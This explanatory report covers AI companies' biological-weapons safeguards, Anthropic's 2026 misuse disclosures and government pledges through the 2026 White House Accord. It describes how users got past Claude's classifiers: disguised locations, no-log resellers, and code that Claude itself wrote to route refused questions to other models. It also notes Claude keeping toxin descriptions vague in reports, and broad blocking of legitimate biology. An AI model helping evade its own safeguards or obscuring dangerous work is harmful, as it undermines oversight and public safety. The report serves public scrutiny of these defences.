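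The conflict sharpened in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. When a classifier flags a question, a less capable model answers it instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that less than 5% of sessions triggered any of the safeguards. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. He still defended the decision, arguing that the realistic alternative was to give everyone the weaker model all the time.

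Two months later the company retrained the classifier with more detailed rules, which cut how often biology questions were switched to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the change should mostly benefit people asking about symptoms, test results or schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional researchers still could not use Fable for much of their work. Anthropic explained that it is often impossible to tell a request's purpose from its content, since anyone making a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen it protects against. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that biology blocks had fallen again, by about 40%, between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, but that Fable still blocked most biology research.

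Biologists who want fewer restrictions can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program. It gives approved professionals access to several Claude models with looser biology safeguards, including Mythos, which is the same underlying model as Fable. Anthropic said in August that it was working with the US government to set up access to Mythos-class models for life scientists. This is better than refusing everyone, but it lets a company's vetting staff decide who can use a research tool that scientists may come to depend on.

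### Monitoring, repairs and bans

Some attacks will get past the classifiers, so Anthropic also looks for them afterwards. It uses monitoring models to examine past conversations. These models can be slower and more accurate because no customer is waiting for an answer. To use Fable 5, customers had to let the company keep their data for 30 days. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), the company may warn, suspend or ban users it suspects of breaking the rules. A ban is useful against someone who needs months of help, although that person could still try another company or open a new account under a false name.

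The company also pays people to report universal jailbreaks and watches forums and black markets for others. Rewards in 2025 ranged from $1,500 to $26,000. When the company learns of a jailbreak, it has a language model write many variations and trains the classifier on them. In a test on attacks collected earlier, training on the first half cut the success rate of the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Retraining takes less than an hour, but testing and deploying the new classifier can take days.

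Anthropic expected that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Over a three-month weapons project, that could mean 9 to 18 days of access. The interruptions are a serious obstacle to an attacker who needs steady help, but much less of one to an attacker who can save up questions for the days when a jailbreak works. Anthropic thought attackers were more likely to need steady help, but nobody has tested that assumption publicly.

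### Keeping the model itself from being stolen

All of these protections run on computers that Anthropic controls. A thief who copied the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run the model elsewhere without the protections. The ASL-3 security standard therefore came with more than 100 new controls. An employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The files are very large, so a low enough limit gives security staff time to notice a theft. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, for example, a one-terabyte file would take 100 days to copy.

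The standard covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or insiders with regular access to the weights. The policy left out the most capable states on the grounds that further tests should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That reason has weakened, because Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that several governments probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes, and that raw access to frontier models could speed these up.

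### The thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, two months after Anthropic. It classed ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its own safety framework. A model is High if it could meaningfully help novices with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was acting as a precaution. In August it also treated GPT-5 as High. The next level, "Critical", is for models that could help create highly dangerous new threats.

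Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches the one for CBRN weapons if it would help people with low to medium resources enough to add substantially to the expected harm from a mass-casualty attack. The company also sets a lower alert threshold to give it time to prepare. Its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model reached the alert threshold in August 2025, but the company judged in November that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level. The three companies ask similar questions about the same kind of person, but "significantly assist", "meaningful help" and "expected harm" are open to interpretation, so the companies' findings on whether a model has reached a threshold are not directly comparable.

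In August 2026, Anthropic said its tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift. For Opus 4, it had said only that it could not rule this out. Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic judged in September that Mythos 5.1 met CB-1. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2.

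Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Expert teams had used the model on difficult research tasks, and in one scenario 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But the model overestimated how original its ideas were, and no team's work scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not said what score would have changed it. His complaint also applies to the 2025 decision. A requirement to rule something out has little force if the company never says in advance what evidence would be enough.

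### What outside testers have found

The most useful independent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which tries to break the safeguards of leading models. In its December 2025 trends report, the institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But for two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. That is a large improvement, but the comparison covers only two models, and the institute found that protection varied widely between companies and between kinds of dangerous request.

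A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break stops casual users who copy a trick from a forum, but not a determined group that has such an expert. It also gives the company more chances to notice the attempt, because most of those hours are spent on failed tries on the company's own servers. Anthropic's higher figure of 50 hours comes from a different contest with different questions, so it is weak evidence about whether its classifiers are better than those the institute tested.

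A bypass can cause problems even after a company has fixed it, as happened in the summer of 2026. Someone found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government responded by imposing export controls on the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic admitted that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Biologists face the same trade-off between blocking misuse and flagging harmless requests, although this bypass did not involve biological weapons.

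### Why the layers do not bind open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, which Anthropic's security controls are meant to protect. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without classifiers or an account, and the developer cannot monitor their conversations. If a tester later finds a weakness, the developer cannot fix the copies people already have. The model may be trained to refuse harmful requests, but users can cheaply remove that training with a little more of their own. According to Anthropic's policy, a model with public weights might therefore never be able to pass the tests that ASL-3 requires.

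The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average, and the AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to eight months that December. Opus 4 is now more than 18 months old. If the gap has stayed near these estimates, people can already download models with similar general abilities, though not necessarily similar abilities in biology.

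On this view, the safeguards at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly keep the newest abilities from would-be attackers until an open-weight model catches up. A delay of a few months can be valuable if governments and companies use it, for example to improve checks on orders for custom genetic material, but is worth much less otherwise. Opponents of strict safeguards can argue that each new restriction on a closed model burdens legitimate scientists, while an attacker can simply wait for an open-weight one. Supporters can reply that the newest models are the most likely to offer attackers help they cannot get elsewhere.

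### Removing dangerous material before training

Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing documents about it from the training data. This is one of the few protections that remain after a model is released. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested it in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, with and without material related to biological threats. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject and did about as well on unrelated tasks. They also resisted learning the missing material through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, whereas refusal training usually fails much sooner.

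The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, which is a serious limitation now that models routinely search the web and read documents that users supply. A more capable model might also use the general biology it still knows to work out some of the missing information, and experiments on small models cannot settle whether it would. The filter also makes mistakes, for the same reasons that a classifier does. When Anthropic tried filtering in 2025, the filter reduced a model's above-chance accuracy on questions about CBRN weapons by only about a third.

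Filtering also makes it harder to offer exemptions. Anthropic can sell one model as Fable to the public and as Mythos to approved biologists because the knowledge is still in it and only the safeguards differ. If the company had filtered that knowledge out of the training data, a vaccine researcher would need a separate model, and the company would have to protect that model from theft too.

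## Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse in biology

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that scientists had used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. The company had closed their accounts without establishing that any of them meant harm. The disclosure prompted Casar's complaint about relying on AI companies. It is one chapter of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and work on conventional weapons.

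This chapter presents five case studies of what some working scientists wanted from a model, whereas uplift trials measure what volunteers can do with one. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases it had found and warned that they were not typical, so they don't show how common such use is. All five involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic reported no biological misuse of Fable or Mythos, its most capable models.

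### The five cases

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe and lasting pain, spread more easily and better evade immunity. Biologists call such work gain-of-function research because it gives an organism new or stronger properties. From the application, the researchers appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. That combination led Anthropic to investigate, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange related to the request.

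The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Its operator routed traffic through the United States to disguise where it came from, and used a service that keeps no record of conversations. The developers had also built a fallback that sent another company's model the questions Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for sending biology questions to more permissive models, because the developers presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and told government authorities and the other affected AI companies. The operator returned within days, and the platform's customers continued to reach Claude through services that keep no records. The chikungunya research also went on, and Claude helped edit its results.

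Another researcher, outside the United States, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how a highly dangerous bird flu virus adapts to mammals. The early-stage plan involved altering the virus in ways linked to airborne spread, and the data suggested the group had physical samples. The researcher was affiliated with a credible institution but hid behind an American server and an automatically generated username. Because classifiers block this kind of work on Anthropic's stronger models, the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged the help to be limited and "primarily clerical". Limited help is plausible because these models cannot do expert-level biology, but "clerical" is an odd word for help that included designing studies.

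Claude probably gave the most substantial help in a case involving orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. More than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller shared one account, and one of them used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application, including its central hypothesis, in about an hour. The proposed work would use live viruses at a state-linked laboratory. The classifier allowed the request because the stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing a gene. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, summarised the project as altering orthopoxviruses to better evade immune defences, which is nearly the opposite of the stated aim. Anthropic was concerned that someone who knows which genes disable the immune system could use that knowledge to strengthen a virus.

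The remaining cases mainly concerned toxins. A researcher in a state-supported programme used Claude to build a catalogue of animal venoms and software for improving on them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines. Some of the catalogued molecules can paralyse. Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions of the agents vague in quarterly progress reports. The classifier barely interfered with either researcher's work, because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from obtaining known weapons of mass destruction, not to restrict new research by experts.

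Anthropic banned the toxin researchers in May for using Claude from countries where it is not available, so the company did not have to decide whether either of them was working on a weapon.

### The count of 35 research efforts

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. It wrote that most were ordinary civilian science and only some had notable potential for misuse. As Gounder pointed out, the company did not give the number in each group, so the number of worrying efforts could be anywhere from two to 17. Some news coverage, including McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, described all 35 as potentially concerning.

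The figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. Universities in the United States and Europe also study dangerous viruses and toxins, and the same search of their accounts might find a similar share of projects that someone could misuse. Anthropic's search also missed anyone whose link to such an institution it had not noticed.

### Dual use and "plausible deniability"

Biological research is "dual use" when the same knowledge can serve peaceful or hostile ends. A scientist who learns how a virus escapes the immune system might use the finding to design a vaccine or to make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic argued that capable weapons developers take advantage of this overlap. A user who announces a plan to kill people is probably an amateur, because capable developers know that AI companies are watching. They ask only questions that a legitimate scientist might ask, which gives them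 "plausible deniability".

Scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gave the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. According to Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Such a researcher could honestly answer every question about an experiment's purpose and still be contributing to a weapon.

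This argument is sound, but if a careful weapons developer looks just like an honest virologist, the honest virologist will find it very difficult to dispel suspicion. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic remarked that the later research materials emphasised how the virus had lost functions, and apparently took this as a sign of disguise. In the orthopoxvirus case, the classifier let the work through because of a similar emphasis on weakening the virus.

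Investigators therefore have to consider who is asking and how they behave, as well as the wording. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed risky experiments on viruses, found the behaviour damning. In *Anthropic Park 2*, he complained that scientists who played down the cases ignored the users' efforts to hide who they were, which he considered out of character for conscientious researchers. But a scientist in a blocked country cannot use Claude without hiding where she is, so a disguised location is weak evidence of anything more than wanting to use Claude. The vague progress reports are harder to explain this way, since getting round a geographic block does not require them, although researchers also conceal details to protect unpublished work.

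Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the evidence could not show whether or how the research was related to a state weapons programme. He said the pathogens are existing public health threats and that the US military also sponsors research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. To judge a case, he would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's funding and other evidence that the country had an active weapons programme. Anthropic withheld the names and countries that outsiders would need for such a check, saying that identifying the scientists could endanger them.

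Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, was similarly cautious about the chikungunya work. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised", he told Volz in an interview quoted in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Volz's phrase "potential plots" suggests more than Anthropic had found. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before its release, also went beyond Anthropic's findings when he told Volz that the report showed "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using the models. Anthropic wrote that it did not assert that the scientists intended harm.

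### How well the safeguards worked

On a favourable reading, Anthropic's safeguards worked and the company was open about what it found. The chikungunya and bird flu cases partly support this. The classifier stopped the original grant request, and the bird flu researcher had to use models well behind the best available. The virologist Marc Eloit, whom Wain-Hobson quotes, thought scientists could have done everything in the five cases without AI, though he also thought AI put the methods within reach of more people.

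However, the word "blocked", used in many headlines, describes only part of what happened. Claude did useful work in every case, if the later editing of the chikungunya results counts. The orthopoxvirus application was complete before anyone stopped it, so a ban could not undo it. The ban on the chikungunya platform lasted only a few days. The classifier did not malfunction on the toxin research, because Anthropic had designed it to ignore much of that work, but the company concluded that no classifier could allow the benefits of such research and also prevent the harm. Anthropic now thinks the only safe way to offer its strongest biological abilities is to check who the users are and keep records of what they do.

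The public knows about these failures because Anthropic reported them, which counts in favour of its candour. Sceptics have still questioned its motives. Ortutay (2026) noted in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that one of its researchers had announced two days earlier that he was resigning over the industry's conduct. Critics also accuse AI companies of spreading panic to show off how powerful their models are. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quoted a social media user who complained that journalists were repeating claims nobody could verify. A company that only wanted to impress investors would probably not have described how its own model helped to write code for evading the model's refusals. But the complaint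 about verification is correct, because Weber and another outside expert, the microbiologist Susan Monarez, reviewed the report, which is different from examining the evidence behind it.

### The company as investigator and judge

A less favourable reading is that a private company decided what to look for, whom to ban and what to tell the state. The facts largely support this reading. Anthropic wrote the rules, chose which institutions counted as adversarial, searched for violations, weighed the evidence and imposed the penalty. It also passed findings on the chikungunya platform to government authorities that it did not name. If those findings identified individual scientists, the scientists may never learn of it or have a chance to respond.

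Wain-Hobson quotes a scientist interviewed by the journal *Science* who worried that companies like Anthropic could decide that a line of research was dangerous and "just shut it down". This exaggerates the company's power, since the chikungunya research continued after the ban. Losing a chatbot account is also much less serious than a criminal conviction. Businesses refuse customers all the time, though a refusal does more harm if scientists come to depend on the tool.

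Someone inside the company has to do the first part of this job, because no government can see what Claude's users type. It is less clear that the company should also make the final decision. An outside body could examine the records in confidence and say whether it agreed with the bans, without publicly identifying the scientists. The biology chapter mentions no such review.

### Honest scientists and unseen attempts

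Some of the people who lost access had probably done nothing more than evade a geographic block. More than a dozen customers shared the account that produced the orthopoxvirus application, so banning it cut off all of them, whatever they were working on. Weber called for restricting the most capable biology tools to trusted researchers and denying them to researchers in Russia, China and North Korea. An honest vaccine researcher in one of those countries would have no legitimate way to get access.

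Critics of strict limits on biology say that such burdens bring very little benefit. The June 2026 essay *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* argued that the company was relying on imagined catastrophes instead of data, and that Chinese models would soon offer the same abilities anyway. The September report partly answers the first complaint because its cases are real, though none involved proven harm. The chikungunya case supports the second, because the platform's developers sent refused questions to a different model. Anthropic did not say which model or whether it answered.

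No company sees everything people do with AI, either. Anthropic has little to examine when a customer reaches Claude through a service that keeps no records, and nobody monitors an open-weight model running on a private computer. Copying makes this worse, and Anthropic reported that seven Chinese AI developers had harvested Claude's answers to train their own models. In Anthropic's own experiments, training a model this way could help it gain dangerous abilities in biology even when few of the harvested answers were about biology, and Claude's safeguards did not carry over.

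Anthropic could also overlook people who don't need to hide. A researcher in a country where Claude is available could have asked for the same help with toxins under her own name. The classifier would have let most of her questions through, and she would not have broken the rule Anthropic used to ban the others.

### Disclosures by other companies, and the law

Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. According to Wain-Hobson, the BBC has since quoted Google as saying that someone had tried to get a complete guide to making biological weapons from its model Gemini. By Anthropic's reasoning, someone who asks so openly is probably an amateur, whereas the five cases involved trained scientists with laboratories.

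Disclosures about other kinds of misuse are more common. Google has described how government-backed hackers use Gemini, including a North Korean group that researched cybersecurity and defence companies, as SecurityBrief Asia reported. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) called Google's quarterly threat report a self-assessment in which the company is "the victim and the hero", a criticism that could apply to any company writing about its own defences. OpenAI has drawn attention to rivals copying its models since early 2025, according to Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also vet users who want their more advanced abilities and monitor accounts, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

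The public does not have to depend entirely on what companies choose to publish, because outsiders sometimes find misuse too. In July 2026, researchers at the University of Cambridge revealed that militants from Nigeria's Boko Haram had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other AI tools, including to design explosive devices. The case involved conventional weapons, and the Irish Times described it as part of the growing evidence that AI is assisting terrorism.

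No US law required Anthropic to build the classifier or publish its findings, according to Gounder, although California and the European Union require developers to report certain serious incidents. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching the attempts and making them public, but called it bad news that the company's efforts were voluntary.

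## Pledges that governments obtained from AI companies, 2023 to 2026

These efforts are voluntary, and since 2023 governments have mostly dealt with that by asking companies to make their promises in public. In the United States this began in May 2023, when the president and vice president called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In July those four companies, Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection gave the White House eight commitments on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

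### What the companies promised about weapons

In 2023 the companies mainly promised to test for weapons risks. They agreed to have their own staff and outsiders "red-team" new models, or try to make them behave harmfully, in tests covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, among other dangers. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out that senior US officials had warned that China and other adversaries might try to steal leading models. None of the eight commitments set a level of danger at which a company would have to hold a model back.

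It was also unclear which models the promises covered. The July version, quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If "current" meant at the time of release, a company had promised nothing about a new model slightly weaker than the best one on the market. The September version instead compared each new model with the company's own most advanced one, so it covered a model that beat the company's previous best even if a competitor had a stronger one.

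In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a more demanding promise to the British and South Korean governments. Most of the big American developers took part, as did Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The Seoul text let companies set their own thresholds, so weapons were covered mainly in the companies' frameworks.

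A promise not to develop a dangerous model goes much further than a promise to test it, but a company that nears its own threshold can change it and still claim to have kept its word. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had all made the Seoul promise, have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain red lines. The institute's reviewers called this "moving goalposts".

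### How far companies kept the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues checked the White House commitments by splitting them into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately. They disagreed on about a quarter of the items, partly because the commitments were vague, and the whole team settled these disagreements.

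The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, the last to join, scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every kind of risk in the commitment, including all four kinds of weapon. A company that tested thoroughly for biological weapons but neglected risks to society would still have scored zero. OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only companies to show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body.

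Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of the 11 mostly do not develop their own models, so they may have had little to protect. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits the scores it reports for individual companies. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who find flaws. The highest was 92%, for labeling AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies passed automatically because they did not make models that produce either.

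All 16 companies had published what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. They could point to much less work on security, which customers cannot see. This suggests that companies keep voluntary promises most reliably when doing so also helps sell the product. Weapons safeguards cost money and turn some customers away, so voluntary promises to maintain them may be less reliable.

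The scores do not show whether the promises changed what companies did, because a company that already tested its models for weapons risks would get full credit for continuing. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because the commitments better matched its existing business practices.

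### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more of what companies do, including whether they have the kind of safety framework that companies promised at Seoul. In the latest edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

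On safety frameworks alone, Anthropic did best with a B-. Mistral received an F and Z.ai a D-, although both had made the Seoul promise. On existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could escape human control, no company did better than a D+. Small changes in grade mean little. OpenAI, for example, fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, just 0.02 short of a C+ on the usual American scale.

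Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute campaigns against building superintelligence and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. That defence is reasonable when the customer is a bank, but a person who wants a weapon will not add controls.

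### What scoring public evidence can miss

A low score in the study by Wang and colleagues may only mean that a company published little. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights, since the details could help a thief. The Future of Life Institute also used news reports and sent companies a survey, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it, which may partly explain their poor grades. Still, a company's failure to disclose information matters when the public has no other way to check its promises.

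Public evidence can also make a company look better than it is. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for a step towards a commitment even if its other conduct contradicted it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, received the two highest grades in the index only weeks before they disclosed their break-ins of summer 2026, and no reader could have predicted those failures from the companies' published policies.

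The AI Safety Index's grades combine governance and transparency with technical risk. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned buyers that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use. An outside tester who tries to break a model's safeguards, as the UK AI Security Institute does, provides better evidence than a policy document of whether the model would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. But the tester needs the company's cooperation to see how it monitors its models or protects their weights.

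### The White House Accord, clause by clause

The Accord of 29 September 2026 includes a promise to bring in outsiders of this kind. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it with Trump, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign. The text is about a page long and sets out four "layers of controls and audits".

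The first layer is internal controls. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the clause, which requires companies to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models" in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". Alignment means whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Companies must also "ensure" that their models do not hack or access computer systems in unintended ways. Taken literally, the clause is weaker on weapons than on hacking, because a company can monitor a model's skill in biology without preventing its misuse.

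The clause does not mention nuclear or radiological weapons, although the 2023 commitments covered both. A company could reasonably read "areas like" to include them. Radiological weapons are probably the more worrying omission, because they were the only kind that met Amazon's standard for material uplift.

The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls are "operating as intended" and whether the company fixes any problems. This helps because people who design a filter are not always the best at noticing its faults. But the team works for the company, and its findings could delay a profitable release.

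For the third layer, an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work as intended, but the company decides what they are intended to do. The classifier that let through most of the toxin research in Anthropic's September report would have passed an audit that checked only whether it did what its developer intended. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* noted that the Accord has no detailed standard for what auditors must test and does not say who they will be.

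The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the control teams and the auditors and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find. The reports bypass managers who might prefer to hide those problems. However, none of the four clauses requires anyone to send the reports to the government or the public.

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Accord has no threshold at which a company must stop. If monitoring showed that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company would have to remedy the "issue", but the text does not specify whether that means adding a filter or withholding the model. The Accord also sets no deadline or penalty and puts no agency in charge of checking compliance. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into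 laws or regulations".

### The first deadlines

The deadlines came two months later, when administration officials met the signatories on 3 December. SpaceX was now listed in place of xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* and TNOnline's *EUA* reported the dates in the White House's statement.

| Part of the Accord | What the companies agreed to do | Date |
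|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan and timetable for critical areas, including cybersecurity and biosecurity | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim" to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

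The companies will coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which several of them belong. The dates make it easier to check whether a company is keeping to the Accord, for example by having an auditor by New Year. More important questions remain open, including what the minimum standards will be and what an auditor must examine. In effect, the companies have agreed to write these standards together.

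Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that is separate from the Justice Department's task force of nearly the same name. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it will coordinate federal policy and report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October, or around the start of February 2027. Outlook India reported that Trump was also considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, but had not defined its powers.

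### What "morally binding" could mean in law

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", a phrase with no fixed legal meaning. Outlook India took it to mean that companies face political and reputational pressure to comply, while the government gains no power to fine them or block a model. The Accord is probably not an enforceable contract either, because the companies apparently received nothing definite in return for their promises.

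A public promise can still have legal consequences if it misleads people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against businesses that deceive customers. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026), a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees this as a way to hold AI companies to their public commitments. The FTC has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choice, but it does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

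The FTC could most easily challenge a false statement about a present fact, such as a company advertising that an independent auditor was checking its biosecurity controls when it had not hired one. A promise of "robust" controls would be much harder to challenge, because nobody can say exactly when a control stops being robust. The FTC would also have to argue that biosecurity mattered to customers, and most people who pay for a chatbot are probably not thinking about biological weapons when they subscribe. A first offence usually leads to an order to stop, with fines only if the company breaks the order.

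US securities law also forbids companies from making false or misleading statements about matters that a reasonable investor would consider important. Anthropic's claims about safeguards carry more legal risk than they did in 2023 because it plans to sell shares to the public. A company that falsely told investors it had an auditor could be in serious legal trouble. But courts often treat general statements of good intentions as sales talk. Investors who sue for fraud must usually also show that the company lied or was reckless, and that they lost money as a result.

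Neither body of law is meant to compensate the victims of an attack, and both give companies a reason to promise less. A regulator can check whether a company met a precise target, such as how quickly it will fix a jailbreak, so a company runs much less risk by promising only to take safety seriously. Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. Such pledges would be easier to enforce, but companies might be less willing to sign them.

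The board committee could matter more in court than the rest of the Accord, because directors who have received a report that the weapons safeguards are failing cannot easily claim that they did not know. Shareholders can sometimes sue directors who ignore such warnings, although these suits rarely succeed.

### The case for self-regulation

Londono called the Accord a positive step in many ways, because it could lead to a self-regulation standard for frontier AI. Supporters of self-regulation argue that companies know much more about their models than officials do, and that a law prescribing particular safeguards could quickly become obsolete. The history of Anthropic's classifiers supports the second point. If a 2025 law had required a large classifier to screen every exchange, it would have ruled out the cheaper two-stage design that Anthropic published in January 2026.

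Wang and colleagues, who criticise how companies kept their promises, also see advantages in voluntary measures. Companies can try different methods and aim for something better than minimising legal risk, and they can follow the same approach in countries with different laws.

Pledges are also attractive because they can be faster than legislation. The companies signed the Accord at a single White House meeting, whereas Congress has not passed a comparable law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a bill that three members of the House published in draft in December 2026, would take effect only after 18 months. Still, the Accord gives signatories three months to hire auditors, and the 2023 commitments had already included outside testing.

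The administration also makes an economic argument. Trump has said that regulation should not "stifle" AI while the United States is ahead, and he praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". This argument would be strong against rules that slowed every model by months, but it is less persuasive against a duty to hire an auditor or publish test results, because the leading companies say they will hire auditors anyway.

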